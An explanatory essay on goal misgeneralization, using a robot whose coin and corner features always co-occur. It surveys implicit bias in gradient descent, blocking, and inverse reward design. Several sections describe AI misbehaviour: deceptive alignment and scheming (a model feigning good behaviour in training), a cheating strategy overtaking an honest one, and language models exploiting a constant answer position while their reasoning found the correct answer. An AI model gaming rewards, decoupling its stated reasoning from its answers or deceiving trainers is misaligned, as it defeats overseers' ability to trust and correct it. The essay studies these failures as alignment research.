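| 2 times | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.974 |
| 4 times | 0.004 | 0.192 | 0.804 |
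| 6 times | 0.006 | 0.648 | 0.346 |
| 6.92 times (limit) | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0 |

The coin ends with about 0.7 percent of the total, compared with 10 percent in the ordinary linear model with the same scales and data. Smaller starting weights reduce the coin's share further. If both weights begin at one millionth, the coin ends with 0.007 percent.

Stopping training early doesn't shift weight to the coin. Berthier shows that a diagonal network's average weights over training approximately follow the lasso's solutions as its penalty falls, so stopping early corresponds to a heavy penalty. For the coin and the corner, those solutions start with no weight on either feature and then put weight only on the corner.

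Weight decay, a penalty on the squared parameters that many developers use by default, pushes the same way. Each weight here is a squared parameter, so the penalty λ(u_g² + u_p²) equals λ(w_g + w_p), which is an L1 penalty on the weights rather than the L2 penalty that splits weight between features. Woodworth and colleagues note that in a network with D layers, penalizing the squared parameters is equivalent to penalizing the weights under a norm with exponent 2/D. With three layers, the penalty on each weight is proportional to its 2/3 power, so splitting the weight evenly gives about 1.26 times the penalty of putting it all on either feature. Explicit weight decay in a deeper model therefore favors a single feature even when the two features have equal scales.

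### How small the start has to be

Woodworth and colleagues write each feature's weight as one squared parameter minus another. The two parameters start out equal, so every weight starts at zero. This lets them study large starting parameters without large starting predictions. They prove that gradient flow approaches the minimum-L1 solution as the starting parameters shrink, and the minimum-L2 solution as they grow. Applying their model to scales of 1 and 3 gives these shares.

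| Starting value of each squared parameter | Coin's share |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.007% |
| 0.001 | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Raising the parameters' starting values from 0.001 to 1 removes nearly all the extra concentration. Parameters that start large need to change only slightly in relative terms to fit the rewards, so compound growth has little time to make one feature's weight much larger than the other's.

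When the scales are close, the starting weights have to be far smaller. With scales of 1 and 1.01 and both weights starting at 0.001 in the simpler model, the coin still gets about 48 percent, although the minimum-L1 solution gives it nothing. Getting it below 1 percent would take starting weights of roughly 10⁻²⁰⁰. In *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation*, Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023) make the underlying point that a solution whose L1 norm is close to the minimum need not be close to the solution that attains it.

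Woodworth and colleagues find that a network with two layers can need exponentially small starting weights to approximate the L1 solution, while one with three or more layers needs only polynomially small ones. In their experiments with nonlinear networks, standard starting values lay at the edge of the large-start regime. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary training concentrates weight as sharply as the small-start limit suggests. Berthier adds that nobody yet knows how to describe the implicit bias of networks much more complex than diagonal ones.

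### Equal scales and head starts

When the scales are equal, small starting weights alone don't make one feature dominate. The two exponential factors in the two-layer model are identical, so the ratio of the weights never changes. Weights that start at 0.001 and 0.003 end at 0.25 and 0.75, and weights that start equal stay equal, however small they are. This agrees with Wind and colleagues' result that, when several solutions tie for the smallest L1 norm, a two-layer network whose weights start tiny and equal approaches the solution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads weight most evenly.

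With three layers, a modest head start can give one feature nearly all the weight. If each weight is the cube of a parameter, the reciprocal of that parameter falls at a rate proportional to the feature's scale, and a parameter that is already ahead pulls further ahead. At equal scales, weights that start at 0.001 and 0.003 end at about 0.015 and 0.985.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a race in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*. The time a feature needs to become significant equals a distance divided by a speed. The feature's starting parameters determine the distance, and its correlation with the outcome (for the robot, its scale) determines the speed. When the starting parameters are tiny, the first feature takes far longer to start growing than it then takes to fit the data. If that feature fits every reward, as either the coin or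 the corner would, the others never grow. Zhao and colleagues prove that deep diagonal networks minimize a modified L1 norm, which multiplies the size of each feature's weight by that feature's distance.

The coin can take nearly everything despite its smaller scale. In the three-layer model with cubes and scales of 1 and 3, this happens if the coin's parameter starts more than three times as large as the corner's and both are tiny. With two layers, the starting values must be more unequal. Starting weights of 0.1 for the coin and 0.0001 for the corner leave the coin with 83 percent. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) points out that the implicit bias changes if the starting values do not shrink uniformly.

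### Gradient starvation

The factor 1 − C multiplies the updates to both features in all these models. Once the corner supplies 90 percent of the reward, the coin's weight grows, relative to its size, at about a tenth of its earlier rate. The weight stops growing when the reward is fully explained. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a version of this effect in classifiers, where learning a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one.

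*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extends the idea to features of different strengths, using cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. This loss scales each example's update by 1/(1 + e^C), where C is the example's score in favor of the correct class. The factor is 0.5 when C is 0 and about 0.007 when C is 5. An example that the model already classifies confidently from one feature therefore contributes almost nothing to learning another.

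In their demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units sorted points in a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, a different architecture and the Adam optimizer all failed to make it use the vertical coordinate again.

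Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained model's response to j. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength, for a network whose output is approximately linear in its parameters. The definition is weak enough that even a learner that divides the reward equally shows starvation, because the coin's contribution under the L2 split also falls as the corner's scale rises.

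The theorem also doesn't cover the robot's case, because it treats features as independent directions in the training data. In a linear model, a coin and a corner that always occur together form a single direction. The paper's remedy, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared output, can't divide the reward between the two either, because the output depends only on the sum of their weights. Starvation does explain why a feature that has fallen behind stays behind, but how far it falls behind depends on the model.

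### Why a proxy might be easier to learn

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give several reasons to expect training to find proxies first. The paper concerns trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on some internal objective. In one example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks red things does just as well in training but ignores blue doors in a new maze.

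They argue in part that caring about a distant goal takes more computation, because the system has to work out what would advance the goal in each situation. A system that values good proxies directly can skip that work. They give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes and would have to infer that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Proxies can also take less information to specify, especially when they relate directly to the system's inputs. For example, early humans could sense pain and food but not DNA.

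The remaining argument is about the order of learning. Gradient descent improves a system in small steps, and each new part has to be useful given the parts already there. If pursuing the goal requires everything that pursuing the proxy requires, plus a model of how the two are connected, the system will tend to learn to pursue the proxy first. Hubinger and colleagues call this argument informal and allow that the system may later come to pursue the goal.

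That condition doesn't hold for the robot. Finding a coin takes a coin detector but no concept of a corner, so neither feature is built on the other. Later training can't correct the robot either, as long as the coin stays in the corner, because a robot that values only the corner predicts every training reward exactly and has no error to learn from.

Langosco and colleagues likewise expect proxies to be easier to learn, because they use simpler features, use features the model's built-in tendencies favor, or provide feedback more often. They cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it. But they say that a correlated proxy and a varied training environment do not guarantee that the agent will pursue the proxy.

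### From one feature to the proxy

The mathematics above does not depend on what the designer wants. Suppose two designers train identical robots in the same room, one wanting the robot to get the coin and the other wanting it to go to the corner. The training data are the same, so the robots learn the same reward. If the corner gets 99.3 percent of the weight, the first designer's robot pursues a proxy and the second designer's robot pursues the intended goal. If the scales are swapped, so that the coin is encoded as 3 and the corner as 1, the second designer's robot is the one that pursues a proxy.

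An experiment by Langosco and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding runs in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This is evidence that one feature can dominate an agent's choices. But as Langosco and colleagues note, the behavior is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to pursue lines rather than yellow things.

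The claim that the proxy takes nearly all the weight therefore assumes that what designers want is usually harder to detect or compute than something that accompanies it. This is plausible for goals such as honesty or a user's long-term interests, which no sensor measures directly. It is much less plausible for a brightly colored coin in an empty room, and finding out which features networks learn most easily requires measurement.

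A more general reason to expect a proxy to take most of the weight is that proxies can outnumber the goal. Hubinger and colleagues observe that when training leaves many objectives indistinguishable, only one of them is intended. Suppose a goal comes with nine perfect proxies and, for all the designer knows, any of the ten features is equally likely to be the easiest to learn. If the easiest takes nearly everything, the goal has a one in ten chance of being that feature. Nine robots in ten would then value the goal hardly at all, whereas a learner that split the reward evenly would give the goal a tenth of it in every robot.

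## The view that the intended goal can hold

The results so far are mostly for weights that start at or near zero. Suppose instead that the robot already values the coin at 1 when it first enters the room where the coin always lies in the corner. It predicts every reward correctly, so it has no error to learn from, and the corner gets no weight however long training lasts. The intended goal can therefore keep its weight despite a perfect proxy, if the robot learned about the coin first. A proxy that the robot learned first can keep its weight in the same way.

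### The nearest point on the line

Gradient descent moves the weights along the scale vector (s_g, s_p), wherever they start. That direction is perpendicular to the line of perfect fits, so training ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting point. This is the minimum-norm solution when the weights start at (0, 0).

Write c_g(0) and c_p(0) for the contributions at the start and C₀ for their sum. Training has to make up the shortfall 1 − C₀, and the two features divide it in proportion to their squared scales:

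c_g = c_g(0) + (1 − C₀) s_g² / (s_g² + s_p²)

c_p = c_p(0) + (1 − C₀) s_p² / (s_g² + s_p²)

With scales of 1 and 3, the coin makes up a tenth of the shortfall and the corner nine tenths.

| Coin at start | Corner at start | Coin at end | Corner at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.45 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
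| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that starts halfway to the right value for the coin ends with a weight of 0.55 on the coin and 0.45 on the corner. A robot that starts by overvaluing the coin, perhaps because coins earned 1.5 in an earlier job, barely lowers that value and learns a negative weight for the corner instead.

Azizan and Hassibi prove the nearest-point result in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) for linear models with more weights than training examples, when the learner takes one example at a time in small enough steps. For any weight vector that fits the data perfectly, they compare its squared distance from the starting weights with its squared distance from the current weights. The difference depends only on the errors the learner has made so far, so it is the same for every perfect fit. The perfect fit nearest to the starting weights is therefore also the one nearest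 to the final weights. Since the final weights are themselves a perfect fit, they are the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights.

The robot that starts at weights of (0.5, 0) and ends at (0.55, 0.15) illustrates this. Its squared distance from the fit that relies only on the coin, (1, 0), falls by 0.025, from 0.25 to 0.225. Its squared distance from the fit that relies only on the corner, (0, 1/3), falls by the same amount, from about 0.361 to about 0.336.

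*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) calls the result well known. Training never changes the part of the starting weights that *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes as not "seen" by the data. For this robot, that part is 3w_g − w_p, which equals 1.5 at both (0.5, 0) and (0.55, 0.15). A suitable start can therefore lead to any perfect fit, as *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) points out. Some of these fits penalize the coin.

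If the starting weights already predict every reward, any optimizer that responds only to the error leaves them unchanged. If the coin's starting weight predicts only part of the reward, the coin's final share depends on the model. In the two-layer diagonal network, each weight grows in proportion to its current size, so a coin weight that starts at 0.5 grows much faster than a corner weight that starts at 0.001. With a scale of 1 for the coin and 3 for the corner, the coin ends with about 98 percent of the reward, compared with 55 percent in the ordinary linear model.

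### Kamin's blocking experiments

The psychologist Leon Kamin described the same effect in animals in 1969. In a typical procedure, an animal first learns that a light signals food. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together before each delivery of food. When the tone later sounds alone, the animal responds weakly or not at all, which shows that the light has blocked learning about the tone. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this because the light already predicts all the food, which leaves no prediction error to strengthen the association between the tone and food.

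Researchers have also reversed the order, presenting the light and tone together first and the light alone afterwards. In some studies, animals and people then respond less to the tone, although this effect is often weaker than ordinary blocking and sometimes absent. Neither the Rescorla-Wagner rule nor gradient descent predicts it. Suppose the robot trains from zero in the usual room, so that the coin contributes 0.1 and the corner 0.9. It then trains in rooms where the coin lies by the door, and never visits the corner. The coin's weight rises until the coin contributes 1, while the corner still contributes 0.9. In a room where the robot can reach both, its reward model therefore predicts a reward of 1.9.

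Reversing the order of the same two sets of episodes leaves the corner's weight at 0. A designer with few examples that separate the goal from the corner should therefore use them at the beginning or mix them in throughout. If she uses them only at the end, she should include some in which the robot reaches the corner and gets no reward.

The evidence from animals is mixed. One study from 1999 found that after animals stopped responding to the light, they began to respond to the tone, as though they had learned about it all along. The linear model cannot produce this result, because it gives a blocked feature a weight of 0. A similar study the same year did not find the effect. In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported fifteen experiments that all failed to produce blocking, and suggested that journals' preference for positive results had made it look more reliable than it is. Soto replied in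 2018 that the choice of stimuli explained the failures, and that current theories of learning predict them.

### What weakens a head start

Something must give the intended goal its head start. If the robot learned to value coins in rooms where they lay in many places, those rooms were separating examples, and the designer could have got the same result by mixing them with the other rooms. Blocking only means that she doesn't have to keep showing them. She could also set the starting weight by hand, or hope that earlier training on other tasks gave the robot the right values.

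If proxies are usually easier to learn, the proxy will get the head start more often. The last rows of the table show that a corner that starts at 1 keeps everything. A partial start also helps the two features unequally when their scales differ. When the coin has a scale of 1 and the corner a scale of 3, a coin that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.55, while a corner that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.95.

Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, gradually removes the advantage of either. A robot with a weight of 1 on the coin and 0 on the corner makes no errors, but the penalty still shrinks its weights at every step. As soon as the coin's weight falls slightly, the predicted reward is too low, and gradient descent makes up nine tenths of the shortfall by raising the corner's weight. The predictions stay almost exactly right while the value moves from the coin to the corner.

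The speed of this drift depends on how quickly the penalty shrinks the part of the weights that the data do not constrain. With a learning rate η and a penalty λ, each step multiplies that part by 1 − 2ηλ. For η = 0.025 and λ = 0.001, it halves about every 14,000 steps. The coin's contribution falls from 1 to 0.55 after the first halving and 0.325 after the second, and approaches 0.1. The corner overtakes the coin after about 16,000 steps, but a designer who watches only the training reward would see no change. Penalizing the distance from the starting weights, instead of from zero, would prevent this drift, but it would preserve bad starting weights just as well.

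### Whether training order favors the goal

On AI safety forums, the debate over training order mostly concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong goal realizes that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change the goal. In *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment*, David Wheaton (writing as DavidW, 2023) argues that the risk depends on which abilities the model develops first. If it understands what its trainers want before it strongly pursues anything, training can direct it at that concept, and it doesn't need a separate proxy. The danger arises if the model adopts a proxy as its goal before it understands the intended one. In a longer post, *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that such an order is unlikely, because he expects a model trained on most of the internet to start with a good but imperfect understanding of how to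 follow directions and of basic ethics.

Some commenters disagreed that understanding a goal leads to pursuing it. One argued that a model can represent the goal perfectly in the part that predicts the world without using it in the part that chooses between plans. Another pointed out that human raters make systematic mistakes, so a model that understood its training well might aim for high ratings.

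A third worried about a model that starts with roughly the right goal. Once the model became capable enough to do equally well in training with many different goals, regularization might push it towards one of the others. In the discussion that followed, a more hopeful commenter gave an argument much like blocking. An agent that earns its rewards by seeking apples gets updates that strengthen apple-seeking, so its goal tends to persist. In the linear model, the hopeful argument holds unless there is weight decay, in which case the worry is justified.

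However, Wheaton's argument doesn't cover the robot, because the argument relies on training situations where a model with the right goal would behave differently from a model with a proxy. When a commenter questioned this, he answered that a perfect proxy was outside the scope of the post, and that he doubted one would survive varied training. Even if the robot understood both coins and corners before valuing either, its rewards would still not favor the coin.

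Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, is less sure that order matters. If stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on a few examples at a time, steadily favors one kind of model, such as one with simpler goals, and can reach it, enough training will erase the influence of the starting point. Assuming that order does matter, he asks which goal is nearest to the one the model already has. Training rewards the specified goal by definition, so a model will probably end up close to it. For example, a model that has learned to collect round gold things needs only a small change to collect gold coins. But very many goals would give a model a reason to deceive its trainers, so one of those may be close too. Being rewarded doesn't favor the coin in the robot's case, because the robot's training rewards the corner exactly as much.

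Two recent analyses find that reinforcement learning can enlarge an initial lead. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) consider a model that chooses among fixed strategies and learns only the probability of choosing each one. Each strategy's update is proportional to its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. If two strategies tie for the highest reward and at least one other earns less, whichever of the two starts out more likely gets larger updates, and the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing. In the linear model, by contrast, the coin's early lead can persist or be diluted, but it doesn't grow.

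Barzdukas and colleagues also tested how training selects between strategies in language models. They trained a small model to act about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then made the model act almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label. But acting as Alice brought more reward than acting as Bob in this training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two strategies bring equal reward.

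Geodesic, an AI safety lab, simulated a similar model and included a case where the rewards differ. An honest strategy solves 80 percent of the tasks and earns 0.8 on average, while a cheating strategy always earns 1. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model learns the honest strategy first, but it switches to cheating with more training. An early lead can determine which strategy the model learns when both earn the same reward, but in this model it only delays the switch to a strategy that earns more. Geodesic cautions that these toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

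In *Cam's Shortform*, a forum thread, one participant suggests training a language model on human preferences before training it on tasks with checkable answers, so that it adopts human values first. Another replies that the later rewards could erode those values if they sometimes encourage cheating, and leans towards a second round of preference training at the end. O'Brien, a researcher at Geodesic, provides some support for this worry, reporting that pretraining designed to encourage good behavior did not protect models from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky advice. But that fine-tuning worked directly against the earlier values, whereas a perfect proxy is compatible with them.

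### Math questions whose answer was always A

An experiment on language models more closely resembles the example of the coin and the corner. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school math problems into multiple-choice questions with four options, where the wrong options reflected common mistakes. In one version of the 1,266 training questions, the correct answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. Solving the problem corresponds to the coin, and choosing A corresponds to the corner.

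Mishra and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families by reinforcement learning, usually with three random seeds. In the first of three training stages, the models answered with a letter alone. In the second, they gave a letter followed by their reasoning, and in the third, they reasoned before answering. They received reward for choosing the correct option and using the right format, but not for the quality of their reasoning. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

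Many models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, chose A on 99 percent of the test questions and got 26 percent right, about the same as guessing. After training on the shuffled version, it chose A 33 percent of the time and got 67 percent right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent, while its rate of choosing A rose from 26 to 94 percent. The larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate and rarely took the shortcut. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B has more parameters than Qwen2.5-7B.

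Some of the models that chose A could still do the math. On a question about how much more one juice box costs than another, Qwen2.5-3B worked out the correct difference of 2 dollars, option D, and then selected A. Mishra and colleagues counted such cases in two ways. A check for the correct number in the reasoning found them on 29 percent of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19 percent for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with almost none after shuffled training. With a language model as judge, the rates were 43 and 66 percent, compared with 11 and 6 percent after shuffled training. The two measures differ enough that the exact rates are uncertain, but both rose sharply in these two models.

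The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 percent of the time on average, compared with 27 percent after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps on shuffled math questions. This almost eliminated the mismatch between reasoning and answer in Qwen2.5-3B, but the judge still found it on 25 percent of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84 percent of the general-knowledge questions. A proxy that a model learned first can thus persist through some later training that contradicts it.

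The robustness of the larger Qwen2.5 models is consistent with blocking. A model that already solves nearly every problem earns nearly all the reward by solving, so the shortcut can add little. For a weaker model, the shortcut is better than the goal because always choosing A earns full reward and solving does not. Each training question that the model would get wrong by solving is in effect a separating example that favors A. The first stage probably increased the shortcut's advantage, since the models had to answer before writing out any working. This explanation is an inference from the design, and Llama 3.1-8B fits it poorly unless it was much less accurate without written reasoning.

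The mismatch between reasoning and answers supports the commenter who distinguished knowing a goal from pursuing it. Qwen2.5-3B could still find the correct answer, but that ability did not determine which answer it chose. Knowing how to do the math is not itself a head start in the linear model, where a head start means weight already placed on the goal.

The rates of choosing A don't show how weight is divided between the correct answer and option A. An agent maximizing a linear reward with weights of 0.45 on the correct answer and 0.55 on option A would choose A every time the two conflicted, and so would an agent with weights of 0.01 and 0.99. These language models also had no separate linear reward with weights to inspect. A closer counterpart to Kamin's procedure would be to train a model on shuffled questions until it solved nearly all of them, then move the correct answer to A. Mishra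 and colleagues ran the two phases in the opposite order.

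## The view that the data leave the goal undecided

With scales of 1 and 3, training on the same episodes can assign the coin a tenth, almost none or all of the reward, depending on the training method and the starting weights. On the fourth view, none of these results is evidence of what the designer wants, so the robot shouldn't act on any one of them. It should keep considering every pair of weights that fits the data, and look for an example where the coin isn't in the corner.

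The claim that the data don't determine how weight is split between the goal and the proxy is part of all four views. The fourth view adds a recommendation, which requires a learner that represents its own uncertainty. Ordinary gradient descent outputs one pair of weights and doesn't record the others that would fit equally well, so the fourth view is more advice about how to build a learner than a prediction of what gradient descent produces.

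### What behavior reveals about a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and infers the reward it is maximizing. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why the observer may fail. Representational unidentifiability arises mainly because multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to every reward, never changes what the agent does. Amin and Singh consider this superficial, since the original and altered rewards are the same incentives in different units. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards explain the behavior seen so far but would lead to different behavior elsewhere. For the robot, weights of (1, 0) and (2, 0) differ only in units, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) would lead to different behavior in a new room.

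They illustrate this with an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square x in a maze. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. The agent's behavior in a maze with different walls shows that y is rewarding. In a further maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

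An experimenter who could build any environment would need few of them to estimate an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's algorithm first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. It then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of experiments grows logarithmically with the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 21 experiments are enough.

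Most experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh ran a simulation in which they could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. They gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1, and the rest nothing. The best method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5 on its worst square. Such methods choose one reward from the many that fit the data, for example by preferring rewards with few nonzero entries, and a second experiment can rule out the chosen reward. The minimum-norm solution for the coin and the corner is the same kind of choice.

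*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that act with some randomness and take better actions more often. Suppose an observer knows exactly how often such an agent takes each of k actions in each of n states. The reward function has nk unknown numbers, but the frequencies in each state add up to 1, so they give only n(k − 1) independent facts and leave n numbers free. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can assign any value to being in each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed behavior. The observer can tell from the behavior how good an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from its immediate reward and how much from the later rewards it makes possible.

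A second set of observations can resolve this. If two agents have the same reward but plan with different discount rates (how much they care about later rewards), or live in sufficiently different environments, their behavior determines the reward up to a constant. But if the discount rates or environments are nearly alike, small errors in the observed frequencies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

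Changing the robot's discount rate wouldn't help it separate the coin from the corner, because the theorem recovers rewards for whole states. Standing in the far corner with the coin is one state with a reward of 1, and the theorem doesn't divide that reward between the coin and the corner. Standing in an empty corner is a different state, which never occurs in training. Cao and colleagues remark in a related proof that an observer gets no information about rewards in states that the agent cannot reach. The robot needs a room where the coin lies somewhere else.

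### A lemma about ambiguous training

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every condition available in training. As long as the coin stays in the corner, the environment is ambiguous between rewarding the coin and rewarding the corner.

Their lemma concerns a training method that may output any agent that performs optimally in training. If the training environment doesn't distinguish the intended objective from one that leads to much worse results elsewhere, the method may output an agent that pursues the wrong objective in new situations. This follows almost directly from the definitions and depends mostly on the assumption that the method may output any optimal agent. Gradient descent from zero doesn't satisfy that assumption, because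 it reaches one particular fit. The lemma therefore shows that the failure is possible but not how likely it is, and it wouldn't apply if the designer knew that her method favored the intended goal.

Friedl and colleagues focus mainly on a proxy that is harder to remove than the corner. Suppose developers train an AI system to label computer code as correct or incorrect, using a human engineer's judgments as feedback. If the engineer judges every training example correctly, "the code is correct" and "the engineer would call it correct" always occur together. The two separate only on examples the engineer gets wrong, and on those the feedback rewards the proxy. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent learns to predict the evaluator. An example that separates the goal from the proxy therefore helps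 only if someone can reward it correctly.

### A probability for every split

A learner can represent its uncertainty as a probability distribution over the weights. Suppose the scales are equal, and before training the robot treats each weight as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the rewards contain no noise, training leaves only the pairs of weights on the line w_g + w_p = 1.

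Under this prior, the sum of the weights and their difference, d = w_g − w_p, are independent, so after learning the sum, d still has mean 0 and variance 2. On the line, w_g = (1 + d)/2, so the coin's weight has mean 0.5 and variance 2/4, a standard deviation of about 0.71.

The mean is the even split, which is also the point with the smallest L2 norm. But the standard deviation is larger than the mean. The coin's weight and the corner's weight each have a 0.24 probability of being negative, and the probability that neither is negative is 0.52. More episodes with the coin in the corner do not change these figures.

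The same calculation for a larger proxy gives the following.

| | Scales 1 and 1 | Scales 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin's mean contribution | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Corner's mean contribution | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation of each contribution | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Probability that the coin's contribution is negative | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Probability that the corner's contribution is negative | 0.24 | 0.17 |
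| Probability that the coin contributes more than the corner | 0.50 | 0.34 |

With scales of 1 and 3, a robot that kept only the mean of each weight would value the corner nine times as much as the coin, even though the full distribution gives a one in three chance that the coin matters more.

The distribution still depends on the features' units. If the prior gives both weights a standard deviation of 1, the contribution of a corner encoded as 3 has three times the spread of the coin's. The Bayesian method moves the arbitrary choice from the optimizer to the prior, where the designer can at least see and change it. For example, if she knows that neither feature is harmful, she can exclude negative weights from the start.

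### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this reasoning to rewards that a designer writes by hand. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what she wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she had in mind. They assume that if her true weights are w*, the probability of her writing the weights w̃ is proportional to

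exp(β × the expected true reward of the behavior that w̃ produces in training)

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over w*.

Every path through the robot's training room includes either both the coin and the corner or neither. If the two features have equal scales, the expected true reward therefore depends only on the sum of their true weights, so the designer's written reward gives information only about that sum. The difference between the weights stays exactly as uncertain as it was under the prior.

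If the designer writes a reward of 1 for the coin and 0 for the corner, the robot will consider it just as likely that she meant the reverse, since both rewards produce the same behavior in the training room. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopt this as a principle, arguing that designers think about the situations in front of them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise assumes that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly. The principle protects a designer who wrote down the wrong one of two equivalent features, but it leaves the robot just as unsure when she wrote down the right one.

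Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for crossing dirt rather than grass, but forgets about lava, which is absent in training and covers 5 percent of the test map. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design infers that any weight on lava would have produced the same behavior in training, and it avoids the lava.

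Another version of Lavaland closely resembles the case of the coin and the corner. Two sensors each identify the terrain, and they always agree in training. In the test, one sensor identifies lava as the target and the other identifies it as grass. A literal robot may head for the lava if the lava is closer than the real target. The cautious robot goes to the target that both sensors identify.

The method also reduced encounters with lava when the robot had no lava feature and received only 50 noisy numbers for each cell. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted the cells into the known terrain types. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the prior has to include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, being uncertain about coins and corners doesn't protect a robot if the designer wanted something else in the room.

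### Caution and its cost

A distribution over weights doesn't by itself make a robot cautious. The expected value of a linear reward is the reward at the mean weights, so a robot that maximizes expected reward acts as if it were certain of those weights. To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample weight vectors from the distribution and have the robot choose the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest.

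In a new room with the coin by the door and the corner empty, the plans compare as follows at equal scales.

| Plan | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Coin only | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Corner only | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Coin and corner | 1 | 0 |

If there is time for both, the robot gets the coin and visits the corner, because every weight vector that fits the data gives the two together a reward of 1. If there is time for only one, it will probably do nothing. In a sample of ten weight vectors, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one penalizes the coin and at least one penalizes the corner. In that case, staying put has the best worst-case reward, even though either trip has a mean reward of 0.5.

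Even if negative weights are excluded, the worst case for either trip is close to 0, so a small penalty for moving can keep the robot where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome counts as zero. If the starting position always has a value of zero, the robot tends to stay there when the rewards are very uncertain. In an initial comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by giving the robot's average behavior in training a value of zero. For the coin and the corner, this choice wouldn't change which plan ranks best, because every pair of weights on the line gives the successful training behavior the same reward.

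*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies a similar idea to outdoor terrain. A robot that learned from human demonstrations failed to avoid water in a new environment because the demonstrations did not fully determine the reward. Different starting rewards might have kept it out of the water, but they wouldn't have solved the general problem of uncertain rewards. The paper's method estimates the uncertainty in each terrain's weight and steers the robot away from terrain where that uncertainty is high.

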